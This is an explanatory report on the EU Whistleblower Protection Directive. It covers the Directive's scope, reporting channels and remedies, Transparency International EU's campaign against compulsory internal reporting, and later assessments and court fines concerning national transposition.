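# Transparency International EU and the EU Whistleblower Protection Directive

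## What the Directive requires and who campaigned for it

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019) sets minimum standards of protection for whistleblowers, people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. A whistleblower might be an accountant who finds false invoices in an employer's books and tells someone able to act on it. Transparency International EU (TI EU), the Brussels office of the anti-corruption movement Transparency International, campaigned for the law with trade unions, journalists' associations and other groups. According to *Evaluating European Whistleblower Protection* (Nowers and Terracol, 2026), only eight member states had a comprehensive whistleblower protection law before the Directive.

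The European Union explained its reasons for the Directive in the recitals, the numbered paragraphs before the articles. People inside an organisation are often the first to know of a threat to the public interest, but fear of reprisal discourages many of them from reporting it (recital 1). The Directive ties protection to work because workers depend economically on the person who could punish them for reporting. It does not cover a passer-by who complains about a factory's smoke, because that person does not face this risk (recital 36).

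An EU regulation applies directly in every member state, but a directive sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation, a step called transposition. Someone who loses a job in Lyon or Gdańsk after reporting fraud will therefore normally rely on French or Polish law, and the quality of the protection depends on how well the national parliament wrote that law. States may go further than the Directive, but Article 25 forbids them to use transposition as a reason to lower existing protection.

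The European Parliament voted for the text on 16 April 2019 and the Council, where national governments sit, on 7 October. The act is dated 23 October, the day it was signed. The European Union published it on 26 November, and it entered into force on 16 December. States had until 17 December 2021 to transpose it, with two more years for the rules on internal channels in firms with 50 to 249 workers (Article 26). Two early commentaries misstate the main deadline. *A Directive to Protect Whistle-blowers*, by the legal scholar Kafteranis, gives May 2021, and Transparency International's position paper *Building on the EU Directive for Whistleblower Protection* (2019) gives October 2021.

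### Who and what it covers

Article 4 protects employees, civil servants, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone who works under contractors or suppliers. It also protects former workers who report what they learned in the job and applicants who report what they learned during recruitment. Protection extends to colleagues and relatives who could suffer for the report, companies that the whistleblower owns or works for, and "facilitators", meaning individuals who help someone report in a work-related context. Article 5(8) limits facilitators to natural persons, so an association that advises whistleblowers does not qualify. Transparency International, which gives such advice, objected that this exposes advisers to pressure to reveal a whistleblower's identity.

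The material scope, the kinds of wrongdoing whose reporting the law protects, is narrower and harder to read. Article 2 lists ten areas:

- public procurement
- financial services, money laundering and terrorist financing
- product safety
- transport safety
- protection of the environment
- radiation protection and nuclear safety
- food and feed safety, animal health and welfare
- public health
- consumer protection
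- privacy, personal data and network security

Within these areas, the Directive covers only breaches of EU acts listed in its long Annex. Article 2 also covers breaches that harm the EU's financial interests, such as fraud against its budget, and breaches of internal-market rules, including those on competition, state aid and some corporate tax arrangements. Conduct that defeats the purpose of the rules can qualify even if it is not formally unlawful (Article 5(1)). By the end of 2024, six later EU acts, including the Digital Markets Act and the regulation on crypto-assets, had amended the Directive. They expanded the Annex but left the articles unchanged.

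Under Article 3, national security remains the responsibility of member states, and the Directive does not apply to defence procurement unless other EU acts cover it. The Directive also does not change the rules on classified information, lawyers' and doctors' confidentiality, the secrecy of judges' deliberations or criminal procedure.

To qualify for protection, a person must have had reasonable grounds to believe, at the time of reporting, that the information was true and fell within the Directive's scope (Article 6(1)). An honest mistake does not forfeit protection. A reasonable suspicion is enough, even about a breach that is very likely but has not yet happened, though recital 43 excludes unsubstantiated rumour and information already fully public. Motive is irrelevant under recital 32, so an employee does not lose protection by reporting out of spite towards a manager.

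Transparency International proposed that courts judge whether grounds were reasonable by asking whether a peer with equivalent knowledge, education and experience could have agreed with the belief. This test works well enough for the truth of the information. The requirement about scope is more awkward, because a nurse or a warehouse worker must have some view of whether the wrong they saw comes under EU law.

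### Channels and deadlines

A whistleblower can report internally, through a channel inside the organisation, or externally, to a competent public authority. Article 7(2) requires states to encourage internal reporting where the organisation can deal with the breach effectively and the whistleblower sees no risk of retaliation. Under Article 10, a whistleblower may still go straight to the authority. This settled a dispute in the negotiations over whether people should have to report to their employer first. Kafteranis called this free choice the Directive's innovation, because several national laws and the case law of the European Court of Human Rights had put internal reporting first.

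Whistleblowers who go public must meet stricter conditions for protection. Article 15 protects them if they have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and the authority has not taken appropriate action by the deadline. It also protects those who go public directly if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same applies if they have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or have little prospect of success, for instance because the authority is colluding with the wrongdoer.

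Private organisations with 50 or more workers must set up an internal reporting channel (Article 8). Those with fewer than 250 may share resources for receiving and investigating reports. Firms covered by certain EU acts, notably in financial services, need a channel whatever their size. Public bodies need one too, but member states may exempt municipalities with fewer than 10,000 inhabitants and any public body with fewer than 50 workers. Transparency International warned that this could exempt most of Europe's municipalities, although they routinely make decisions on public contracts and environmental protection.

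Whoever runs an internal channel must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement (Article 9). Authorities have the same deadlines, but may take up to six months to give feedback in duly justified cases (Article 11). Feedback means information on what the recipient has done or plans to do, and why, so an organisation can meet the deadline while its investigation is still open. Recipients may not reveal the whistleblower's identity to anyone beyond authorised staff without the whistleblower's explicit consent, unless the law requires it for an investigation or court case (Article 16).

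### Retaliation, proof and remedies

Under Article 19, states must ban every kind of retaliation, even if someone only threatens or attempts it. The article lists fifteen groups of examples. These include dismissal, demotion, a bad reference, ostracism, blacklisting across an industry, cancellation of a supplier's contract and referral to a psychiatrist. Harm counts as retaliation only if the report prompted it (Article 5(11)), and an employer is unlikely to give that reason in writing.

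Article 21(5) reverses the burden of proof. The whistleblower must show that they made a report and suffered harm. The court then presumes that the harm was retaliation, and whoever took the harmful measure must prove that it rested on "duly justified grounds". Suppose a company dismisses an engineer two months after a safety report and produces a record of late arrivals. If the lateness is real, a court might accept it as a justified ground, even if the company tolerated the same lateness in everyone else. Transparency International wanted national laws to adopt the stricter wording of recital 93, under which the employer must prove that the measure "was not linked in any way" to the report. In 2026 Nowers and Terracol still considered "duly justified grounds" ambiguous enough to leave whistleblowers with a significant burden.

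States must provide full compensation for damage (Article 21(8)) and access to interim relief, meaning temporary help from a court while the case runs (Article 21(6)). Both apply "in accordance with national law", and the text does not expressly require reinstatement. A whistleblower who reports under the Directive is not liable for breaking a confidentiality clause, and can rely on the report to seek dismissal of a claim for defamation or disclosure of trade secrets. Under Article 24, no employment contract or other agreement can waive these rights.

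The immunity applies only if the person had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach. Protection at work does not have this condition, so, as Transparency International pointed out, the same report could protect someone from dismissal but leave them open to a lawsuit. The immunity also does not apply if obtaining the information was a "self-standing criminal offence" (Article 21(3)), and Kafteranis doubted that a whistleblower could know in advance what that term covers.

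Article 23 requires "effective, proportionate and dissuasive" penalties for anyone who hinders reporting, retaliates, brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower or breaches the duty of confidentiality. It does not set amounts or list failure to set up a channel or follow up a report, and Transparency International asked states to penalise those failures too. States must also penalise people who knowingly report false information. Transparency International opposed any special penalty for this, arguing that defamation and criminal law already cover such cases and that a further threat would deter hesitant people with honest concerns.

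### What it leaves to the states

The largest choice left to member states is whether to protect people who report wrongdoing under purely national law, which Article 2(2) permits but does not require. Transparency International's *A vital chance for whistleblower protection* (2020) illustrates this gap with the case of Konstantin Ivanov, a Bulgarian traffic police officer. In 2011 he reported that officers had orders not to stop cars belonging to companies and individuals that gave money to the interior ministry. Officials falsely accused him of breaking rules over his 20-year career, and he resigned under threats. In March 2020 a hospital director fired Renata Piżanowska, a Polish midwife, after she warned on Facebook that staff lacked masks and gloves. In Transparency International's reading, the Directive's minimum requirements would have protected neither of them, since most police corruption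 and occupational safety are outside its scope.

The boundary has since changed for corruption. eucrim's *Directive on Combatting Corruption Adopted and Published* (2026) describes a new EU law, published on 11 May 2026, that harmonises the definition of corruption offences in every member state except Denmark and generally gives states 24 months to transpose it. Baker McKenzie's *New EU Anti-Corruption Directive enters into force* (2026) notes that the law also requires these states to ensure effective whistleblower protection.

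States also decide whether organisations and authorities must accept and follow up anonymous reports (Article 6(2)). A person who reports anonymously and is later identified has the same protection as any other whistleblower (Article 6(3)). Article 20 requires states to ensure access to free, independent information and advice, and to legal aid in criminal and cross-border civil proceedings under existing EU rules. Financial assistance and psychological support are optional, so a whistleblower who wins in court after several years may have had no income or public financial help during that time.

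Article 27(3) required the European Commission to report by 17 December 2025 on how the Directive had worked and whether to widen its scope, in particular to workers' health and safety. The evaluation was still under way on 27 November 2026, when national experts discussed a study's preliminary findings in Brussels, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission.

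### The organisations

Several bodies share the name Transparency International, but sources often credit both the lobbying and the later reports on national laws to "Transparency International". A list of campaign signatories published by Transparency International EU (TI EU) has separate entries for Transparency International, TI EU and national chapters such as those in Denmark, Estonia and France.

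Transparency International EU (TI EU) lobbied in Brussels on behalf of the Transparency International movement. Whistleblowing International Network's *Now is the time for every European government to protect whistleblowers* (2020) says TI EU leads the movement's EU advocacy, in cooperation with more than 100 chapters worldwide. TI EU says it worked for three years with chapters, civil-society groups, trade unions and journalists' associations.

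Eurocadres, a trade union organisation representing six million professionals and managers, started WhistleblowerProtection.EU, the coalition that ran much of the campaign. Eventually 89 unions and non-governmental organisations joined. The programme for the launch in Brussels on 17 October 2016, recorded by EPSU, the European federation of public service unions, listed Martin Jefflén, president of Eurocadres, as the first of five speakers and Carl Dolan, director of TI EU, as the last. Transparency International France and Transparency International Ireland signed in their own names. The founding text, industriAll Europe's *Platform statement*, treated whistleblower protection as a matter of workers' rights in most cases, but called for a law that also covered people who are not employees.

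The TI Secretariat in Berlin, the movement's international office, publishes most of its whistleblowing reports. The 2019 position paper is on TI EU's website, which may explain some of the confusion, but Marie Terracol of the Secretariat wrote it and it carries the Berlin address. On the day of the Council vote, the Secretariat announced in Transparency International's *EU countries’ chance to lead on whistleblower protection* that it would monitor transposition. The Secretariat published the movement's most recent assessment, *How Effective Is Whistleblower Protection in the EU?* (Rebegea and Terracol, 2026), with Transparency International Ireland (TI Ireland) and the Whistleblowing International Network. TI EU is not among the publishers.

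The Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) is a charity based in Scotland that supports civil-society groups working with whistleblowers. In June 2020 it launched the EU Whistleblowing Meter, an online tracker of the Directive's transposition, with support from Eurocadres and TI EU. A year later the three announced its successor, the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, which WIN and TI Ireland now host with funding from the European Commission. TI EU helped start the monitoring, but others have since done most of the writing.

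WIN also scored all 27 national laws with the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower organisation. *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict* (Nowers, 2026) compares that scoring with the assessment by Rebegea and Terracol and with a third study. Ida Nowers, who leads the Monitor from TI Ireland, contributed to the Rebegea and Terracol report, and many national experts worked on both that report and the scoring, so the two are not fully independent.

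## The campaign for the Directive and the evidence of its influence

### From a survey to a proposal

Transparency International had documented how weak national whistleblower protection was years before the EU agreed to act. Its 2013 survey drew on country studies by researchers across the then 27 member states. Only Luxembourg, Romania, Slovenia and the United Kingdom had advanced provisions, and seven states had very limited ones or none, according to a summary in *Anti-bribery and Corruption Policies in International Sports Governing Bodies*. The survey also collected the national words for "whistleblower", almost all of which were negative, as the political scientist Allison Stanger noted in *Democracy's Tripwire* (2020).

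The campaign grew out of a dispute over the Trade Secrets Directive, which protects companies' confidential business information. That law shields whistleblowers who reveal such information only if they "acted for the purpose of protecting the general public interest". Transparency International (2019) contrasted this condition with the later Whistleblower Protection Directive, under which motive does not matter. The WhistleblowerProtection.EU coalition recalled in *Santa came early to whistleblowers. Now the work starts* (2019) that whistleblowing became the most debated part of the trade secrets law in 2014 and 2015. Unions and other groups that wanted a separate law stayed in touch afterwards.

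The campaigners first faced a legal obstacle. The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and the Commission maintained that they provided no basis for a general whistleblower law. It still held this view in April 2016, when Eurocadres called the first meeting of the future coalition. On 4 May, the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament presented a draft directive to show that a legal basis existed. The legal scholar Vigjilenca Abazi, who helped to present the draft, told Stanger that having a text in hand "made all the difference" to attitudes. In *Reflections from the European Whistleblowing Conference* (2025), Abazi recalled that governments used arguments about EU powers to hide their political reluctance.

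Scandals were changing those attitudes too. In 2014 the LuxLeaks affair broke after Antoine Deltour, an employee of PricewaterhouseCoopers in Luxembourg, gave a journalist the tax rulings of more than 300 multinational companies. The new Commission president, Jean-Claude Juncker, had been Luxembourg's prime minister when the country adopted many of the tax rules involved. The Panama Papers followed. Stanger also argues that the murders of two investigative journalists, Daphne Caruana Galizia in Malta in October 2017 and Ján Kuciak in Slovakia four months later, made an EU law seem more urgent.

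The coalition launched in October 2016. The copy of its founding statement kept by industriAll Europe lists 44 distinct signatories, including TI EU and Deltour's support committee. The statement was the only text the members agreed jointly. They shared information through a mailing list and regular meetings, but each organisation lobbied in its own name, which makes it hard to separate one member's influence from another's.

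In November 2016 the Commission committed to investigating a directive, according to the University of Greenwich's *Three-tiered whistle-blower protection*, a submission to Britain's national assessment of university research. A study for the Commission in July 2017 estimated that effective protection would be worth €5.8 billion to €9.6 billion a year in public procurement alone. In the Commission's public consultation, 99.4% of the 5,707 responses were in favour of protecting whistleblowers. Eurocadres and other coalition members had written a template response, which the campaign group WeMove.EU had circulated widely, so the figure is better evidence of the coalition's reach than of public opinion.

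Parliament adopted a resolution in October 2017 calling for a "horizontal" law, one that would cover every sector. Virginie Rozière, a French Socialist, was the rapporteur, the member responsible for the text. Transparency International EU said the resolution was in line with international principles, including those of its own movement. The following month the coalition gave the Commission a petition with 81,063 individual signatures.

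The Commission published its proposal on 23 April 2018. *A Matter of Life & Death*, an article in the journal eucrim, explains that the proposal extended the EU's existing sector-by-sector rules to more areas. The proposal did not adopt the horizontal approach, but TI EU welcomed it in *New EU proposal for whistleblower protection is a bold step* (2018), while asking Parliament and the Council to strengthen it.

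### The dispute over internal reporting first

The proposal required employees to report inside their organisation before going to an authority. Contractors, volunteers and other non-employees could go to the authority directly. Transparency International's *Whistleblower Protection in the European Union* (2018) sets out the four exceptions. An employee could skip the internal step if:

- no internal channel was available, or the employee could not reasonably be expected to know of one
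- the subject of the report made it unreasonable to expect internal reporting
- there were reasonable grounds to believe that an internal report could jeopardise an authority's investigation
- other EU law already entitled the employee to report directly

Transparency International objected that these exceptions left out obvious cases, such as an employee who feared retaliation or exposure, and that they were vague. A bookkeeper who suspected the finance director of fraud and went straight to the regulator would have to guess whether the "subject" of the report justified this, and might learn the answer only from a judge, after years of expensive litigation. An organisation could even dismiss someone for reporting an offence to the police without first reporting it internally. Transparency International added that in many member states, whole categories of employees have a legal duty to report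 breaches to the authorities.

Transparency International EU's allies raised other problems with the proposal. The Whistleblowing International Network (2018) warned that employers would gain three to six months to discredit a whistleblower before any authority heard the allegation. Martin Jefflén, the president of Eurocadres, argued in WhistleblowerProtection.EU's *Change the whistleblower protection directive* (2019) that the whistleblower would have to prove that an exception applied. He also pointed out that the proposal recognised only reports made through a dedicated channel. An engineer who raised a safety problem with a manager in the ordinary way would have had no protection.

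Employers wanted a stricter requirement to report internally first. In *The EU proposal on whistleblower protection*, BusinessEurope called internal reporting "the very first principal rule" and complained of too many exemptions. The federation wanted to allow external reports only where a company had no valid reason for failing to act. It feared that unfounded or irrelevant disclosures could ruin a company's reputation or pass sensitive information to competitors.

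The governments' reasons are less well documented, because the Council negotiated in private. Stanger attributes the French position to a national law of December 2016, Sapin II, which already set an order for reporting, first to the employer, then to an authority and then to the public. France opposed anything that conflicted with that law. A Greens/EFA campaigner told Stanger that Germany had a strong tradition of loyalty to the employer and wanted outside reporting to be a last resort.

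Nobody seriously disputed that most people report internally first. Jefflén put the share at 90–97%, and the Greenwich submission describes a study of 1,000 calls to a British advice line in which people typically started internally and went further when that failed. Jefflén accepted internal reporting as a good principle but added that "a good principle can make a disastrous law". The figures support this view, because a legal requirement to report internally first would have changed little for most people and burdened the few who preferred to go outside, presumably including those with most to fear from their employer. BusinessEurope's concern about reputation also applies more to publication than to a confidential report to a regulator.

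### How the requirement fell

Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee adopted its negotiating position on 20 November 2018. Transparency International EU's *EU whistleblower protection heads in the right direction* (2018) reported that the committee had removed the requirement to report internally first, strengthened confidentiality and allowed anonymous reporting.

On 14 December 2018, the Council's legal service advised that the proposal had the wrong legal basis and should be split into five laws, in an opinion that was leaked to the press. The Council kept a single law, but the position it announced on 25 January 2019 still required whistleblowers to report internally, then externally, and only then publicly, with exceptions "in some specific cases". The National Whistleblower Center (2019), an American group, quoted this position in a letter to Parliament and warned that whistleblowers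 would lose protection if they had to report internally first. Stanger quotes the same letter as stating that no major US whistleblower law required internal reporting first.

The final stage took place in trilogues, closed negotiations between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. On 14 February TI EU published an open letter, *Making whistleblowing work for Europe* (2019), urging the Council to accept Parliament's position. The letter argued that direct reporting would give employers a reason to make their own channels safe. Jefflén counted 79 signatories to a letter on the same issue. Five whistleblowers, including Deltour, sent their own appeal on 25 February.

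By then another leak, a German diplomatic cable of 20 February, had revealed that France, Germany, Italy, Austria and the Netherlands regarded the "tripartite reporting path" as a red line. Stanger rightly concludes from this that they opposed making internal reporting optional, but is wrong to call the Commission's original proposal flexible, as the four exceptions show. On 28 February Rozière criticised the same five governments for clinging to the Commission's three stages, as Agence Europe's *Virginie Rozière points finger at attitude of several Member States* reported. Belgium and Bulgaria had openly opposed the requirement.

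A trilogue on 4 March failed. In *Whistleblower* (2019), the German Green MEP Sven Giegold wrote that under the Council's system, a whistleblower might wait a year for feedback from the employer and then the authority before being protected for going public. Parliament's system would have cut the wait to between two and four months. Giegold expected Italy to change sides within a day and noted that European competition authorities, as well as campaigners, had criticised the Council's position.

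The coalition concentrated on governments that looked vulnerable. The Whistleblowing International Network prompted a debate in the Dutch House of Representatives, and on 7 March it wrote to the Dutch justice minister, Ferdinand Grapperhaus, and the other EU justice ministers. The German justice minister, Katarina Barley, was in an awkward position because she was leading the Social Democrats into the May 2019 European elections while her party's group in Parliament opposed the requirement.

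The campaigners also used petitions. Transparency International EU's *Historic day for whistleblowers as EU agrees pathbreaking legislation* (2019) described more than a quarter of a million signatures as supporting protection for people who reported externally first. The coalition reported, however, that 100,652 people had signed a new petition with several demands, including the right to contact law enforcement directly, and that three other organisations had collected the remaining 180,000 signatures over several years. Many of those 180,000 therefore probably predated the dispute over external reporting.

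Negotiators reached a deal in the early hours of 12 March. According to Stanger, France and Germany had changed position in the last three days. TI EU's campaign page dates the deal to April 2019, apparently because TI EU confused it with Parliament's vote on 16 April, but its press release from the day of the deal gives the correct date.

The agreed text removed the obligation to report internally first, so the four exceptions were no longer needed. According to a recital, whistleblowers should be "able to choose the most appropriate reporting channel". The governments that had wanted internal reporting to come first kept only an instruction that states encourage it. Transparency International warned states not to treat this instruction as permission to restrict direct reporting.

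### What Transparency International asked for and what it got

TI EU says that the Directive includes "many of our key recommendations". Transparency International published 14 recommendations on the proposal in 2018 and a second set on the final text in 2019, so it is possible to check. Eight of the 14 led to a full or partial match in the Directive:

| Request in 2018 | Final text | What Transparency International still wanted in 2019 |
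|---|---|---|
| Direct reporting to authorities | Available to everyone the Directive covers | No national restrictions |
| Motive irrelevant | Penalties only for knowingly false reports | No special penalties for these either |
| Stronger confidentiality | A separate article with limited exceptions | Consent, where possible, before a report goes to another authority |
| Acknowledgement of internal reports | Required within seven days | No further request |
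| Easier burden of proof | Whistleblower shows only a report and harm | Employer must prove that the two had no link |
| Rules on anonymous reports | Protection for people identified later | A duty to accept and follow up such reports |
| Full financial and other remedies | Full compensation, under national law | Non-financial remedies as well |
| Protection for more people | Former workers, colleagues and relatives included | Suspected whistleblowers and advice groups included |

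Some changes to the proposal closely follow Transparency International's wording. The proposal would have penalised "malicious or abusive" reports, which would have encouraged courts to examine motive. Transparency International asked for liability only where someone knowingly made a false report, and the final act adopted that test. The proposal also required whistleblowers to show reasonable grounds for believing that the harm was retaliation. Transparency International objected, and the final act dropped the requirement.

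In 2019, Transparency International repeated its other six requests, which were still largely unmet. It asked for a broader material scope, reporting channels in every public body, procedures to protect whistleblowers within those channels, an independent national authority, published data, and penalties for breaking any duty under the Directive.

Direct reporting was a real change from the proposal, and remedies partly improved. Free advice and the existing penalties are harder to count as gains from the negotiations, because Transparency International, which praised both in 2019, had already praised them in the Commission's proposal a year earlier. The campaign may have helped to put them in the proposal or stopped the Council from removing them, but comparing the texts cannot establish either. Blueprint for Free Speech, another campaign group, measured the Directive against 23 principles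 of its own. It judged that the text partly fulfilled eight and omitted four or left them to member states.

### How much Transparency International EU caused

Parliament, Eurocadres, the Whistleblowing International Network, American lawyers and at least two governments all opposed compulsory internal reporting, as TI EU did. The final text could therefore have matched TI EU's position even if TI EU had published nothing on the subject, so the match does not by itself show that TI EU influenced the law.

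*Is It freedom?* (2021), by the business ethicist Wim Vandekerckhove, analyses messages on the coalition's mailing list from February 2017 to April 2019, together with two Parliament resolutions, the Commission's proposal and the text that Parliament approved. It concentrates on two of the coalition's aims, a scope based on the public interest and protection for internal, external and public reporting. It interprets these aims through a philosophical disagreement between Isaiah Berlin and Quentin Skinner about freedom. For Berlin, people are free in the negative sense when nobody interferes with them. Skinner argues that people are also unfree if they depend on someone else's goodwill, even if that person leaves them alone. On Skinner's view, an employee who must report to the employer first is less free even if the employer behaves well.

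Vandekerckhove's conclusions concern how a whistleblower's freedom relates to autonomy and the public interest. The study does not measure how far each organisation influenced the law, which would be difficult with its sources. A mailing list shows what campaigners told each other, but not why a French or German minister gave way. The messages also begin after the Commission had agreed to investigate a directive, so they cannot show why the Commission changed its mind about the legal basis.

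Vandekerckhove was also a participant, having advised the Commission on its impact study in June 2017. In its submission, Greenwich credits his research with shaping the Directive and cites a testimonial from the president of Eurocadres. Universities submit such case studies to show their influence, so this one has the same weakness as a campaign group's account of its own success.

Stanger gives the fullest account of the campaign and names TI EU, Eurocadres and the Whistleblowing International Network as the organisations that coordinated the lobbying. She had copies of the leaked documents, which are good evidence of what governments wanted in February 2019. To explain why they changed course, she relies mainly on campaigners, including TI EU's Nick Aiossa, and their allies in Parliament. Her notes list no interview with a French or German official. She cites TI EU's campaign page even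 for her statement that the Commission, the Romanian presidency of the Council and Rozière played critical roles.

Praise from allies is no more precise, and none of it credits TI EU with a particular amendment or a government's change of position. WhistleblowerProtection.EU called Transparency International's lobbying experience "immensely important", but gave Parliament's resistance and Rozière much of the credit for ending the internal reporting requirement. Its most specific claim of influence on a government is that parliamentary debate in the Netherlands helped to change the Dutch position, and it credits that debate to the Whistleblowing International Network. Abazi singled out Marie Terracol, who worked for the TI Secretariat rather than TI EU. Still, these allies saw the campaign from the inside and their accounts broadly agree, so it is reasonable to believe that TI EU was one of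 its main organisers.

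## What the monitoring reports found in national law and practice

The Directive's value to whistleblowers depends on the 27 national laws that implement it. Transparency International, the Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) and the Commission have assessed those laws, mostly by reviewing their text. There is much less evidence of what happens to people who report, and it is more recent.

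### Late laws and fines

By 17 February 2021, ten months before the deadline, 18 of the 27 member states had not begun transposing the directive or had made minimal progress. This count comes from a joint report with Transparency International, summarised in Whistleblowing International Network's *Are EU Governments taking whistleblower protection seriously?* (2021). *Are EU countries failing to protect whistleblowers?* (Terracol and Nowers, 2021) lists five states that had passed laws by the day of the deadline: Denmark, Lithuania, Malta, Portugal and Sweden.

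The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), its report on whether national laws conform to the Directive, gives the number as three states, excluding Denmark and Lithuania. The Commission counted only states that had also notified it of complete transposition. Nowers later put the number at four but did not list the states.

Meeting the deadline did not guarantee a good law. As Terracol and Nowers reported, Malta's parliament rushed its bill through in a few weeks without consultation. Portugal's law restricted direct reporting to authorities, a right the campaigners had fought to secure in Brussels. The Dutch government, already late, said it had no time to revise a draft that both employers and employees had criticised.

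In January 2022 the Commission opened infringement proceedings, its procedure for breaches of EU law, against 24 member states. It took six of them to the Court of Justice in March 2023. The Court ruled against Poland on 25 April 2024 and imposed a lump sum of €7 million plus €40,000 a day, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *ECJ fines Poland for failing to implement EU Directive on Whistleblowing*. The other five judgments came on 6 March 2025. The Court of Justice of the EU's *Failure to fulfil obligations* (2025) lists lump sums of €34 million for Germany, €2.3 million for the Czech Republic, €1.75 million for Hungary, €500,000 for Estonia and €375,000 for Luxembourg.

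These five sums total €38.925 million, or €45.925 million with Poland's. Nowers gives "over 3.8 million" for all six states, which looks like a misplaced decimal point in the total for five. Estonia also faced €1,500 a day if it had not transposed the Directive by the date of the judgment. According to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor, Estonia's law had taken effect the previous September, so it may never have owed the daily penalty.

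All six states paid financial penalties for transposing the directive late. By April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the defects it had found in national laws, according to the EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026).

### What the national laws lack

*How well do EU countries protect whistleblowers?* (Terracol 2023) reviewed 20 of the 25 national laws adopted by then. It tested them against four requirements that Transparency International had lobbied for: direct reporting to authorities, full remedies, penalties for mistreating whistleblowers, and free advice. It concluded that 19 of the 20 countries failed at least one test.

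| Requirement | Countries whose whistleblower law falls short | Could another national law fill the gap? |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted direct reporting | Italy, Lithuania, Portugal, Slovenia | No, though courts may read the restrictions narrowly |
| Full compensation | Belgium, Hungary, Ireland, Netherlands, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden | Yes |
| Remedies other than money | Bulgaria, Czech Republic, Germany, Latvia, Portugal | Terracol does not raise this |
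| Penalties for all four violations of whistleblower protection in Article 23 | Denmark, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania, Slovenia, Sweden | Yes, as in Hungary |
| Free individual advice | Denmark, Hungary, Ireland | Terracol does not raise this |

Slovak law invalidates any measure an employer takes against a whistleblower without the consent of the national whistleblowing authority. This could save the job of someone facing dismissal, but the law does not mention financial compensation, so it offers much less to someone whose colleagues have harassed them. Belgium, Ireland and Sweden cap compensation for employees, regardless of how much they have lost.

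Penalties are often harsher for whistleblowers than for people who retaliate against them. Every law in the review except Lithuania's penalises knowingly false reports. In Greece the minimum sentence is two years in prison. In France, a knowingly false report to an authority can bring five years in prison and a €45,000 fine, while someone who retaliates against a whistleblower faces a similar fine but no prison sentence.

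The figure of 19 out of 20 should be read with caution. Terracol says that countries fail on compensation and penalties only if no other national law fills the gap. Seven countries fail tests that do not carry this condition. Four of them restrict direct reporting, and three provide no individual advice. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Germany appear in the table only because their laws offer money but not reinstatement. Nowers and Terracol acknowledged in 2026 that the Directive does not expressly require reinstatement.

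France and Greece do not appear in the table, but Terracol counts their harsher penalties for false reports as a breach of the Directive. Austria and Spain are then the only countries with no failure listed, although only one country complies according to the headline figure. The review is good evidence that most of these laws have gaps, but seven is the safer count of countries in clear breach. Terracol did not examine how the laws worked in practice.

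The review also covered five areas where the Directive invites states to do more than the minimum, and no country followed best practice in all of them. Only eight laws covered a comprehensive range of breaches. Greece, Hungary, Portugal and Romania covered only the breaches of EU law that the Directive requires. Belgium protects reports of any violation in the public sector, but in the private sector it protects only reports of violations in the areas the Directive covers. A cleaner employed by a private contractor to work in a ministry would struggle to know which rule applied. Ten of the 20 countries required authorities to accept and follow up anonymous reports.

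Transparency International's *EU Whistleblower Protection*, written three years after the deadline, extended the four tests to all 27 states. It found that 25 needed to amend their laws and that 12 of the laws had an adequate scope.

The Commission's July 2024 report covers the 24 states that had declared complete transposition by 17 December 2023. Like Terracol, the Commission and its outside researchers assessed the laws rather than how they were applied. They found that several states required people to report internally first or allowed direct reporting only in certain circumstances. Some states offered information on a website instead of individual advice. A few appeared to make protection depend on the whistleblower's motive, which the Directive rules out.

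The European Commission also found faults that Terracol had not tested for. Most states had restricted whistleblowers' immunity from lawsuits for defamation, data protection breaches or disclosure of trade secrets, for example by excluding public disclosures or people who help the whistleblower. Most had made mistakes in the rules for handling internal reports. Several had left out EU acts added to the Annex after 2019. Similar omissions could also affect people who report breaches of newer laws such as the AI Act.

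The Commission interpreted "duly justified grounds" in the burden of proof rule as strictly as Transparency International had hoped. According to its report, the employer must prove that the harmful measure "was not linked in any way to the reporting". But some states required whistleblowers to show that their report was lawful, or to produce initial evidence that the measure was retaliation. One state applied the reversed burden of proof for only two years.

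The Commission can sue member states, so its opinion that a law breaches the Directive matters more than a campaign group's. But its report mostly refers to "several", "a few" or "roughly half" of the states without naming them, which makes its findings hard to check or to compare country by country with Terracol's.

In *Raising the Floor* (2026), the Government Accountability Project and WIN scored all 27 laws against 20 standards of best practice. Scores ranged from 10 to 18 and averaged 14.2. Compliance was highest on who the laws protect (94.4%) and the range of retaliation they prohibit (90.7%). It was much lower on what happens after retaliation, with non-compliance at 59.3% on the reversed burden of proof, 50% on full compensation and 44.4% on interim relief.

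The weakest result, 85.2% non-compliance, was for "duty speech", or disclosures that people make as part of their ordinary work. In most states, the law protects these disclosures, such as a quality inspector telling a manager about a fault, only if they go through a prescribed channel. Martin Jefflén of Eurocadres had warned that the Commission's original proposal had the same problem.

Several of the standards go beyond the Directive, so an average score of 14.2 out of 20 does not mean that the average state complies with 71% of it. The International Bar Association assessed the Directive itself in 2021 and gave it 16 or 16.5 out of 20 (WIN's two articles give different figures). If the scales are comparable, a state that copied the Directive faithfully would score about the same.

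Assessments of the same laws can also differ depending on the standard used. The Government Accountability Project found 83.3% compliance on broad material scope, while Transparency International considered the scope adequate in only 12 of 27 countries. The scoring also overlaps with Transparency International's work. The acknowledgements name reviewers for 15 countries, and six of those reviewers were Transparency International chapters or people affiliated with one.

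### Evidence from practice

The April 2026 report by Rebegea and Terracol examined court cases and the performance of national authorities as well as the statutes. It drew on contributions from 19 national experts from Transparency International chapters, Whistleblowing International Network (WIN) and the EU Whistleblowing Monitor. TI EU hosted the Brussels event where the publishers released the report, according to WIN's *TI Publishes Report on the Effectiveness of EU Whistleblower Protection* (2026).

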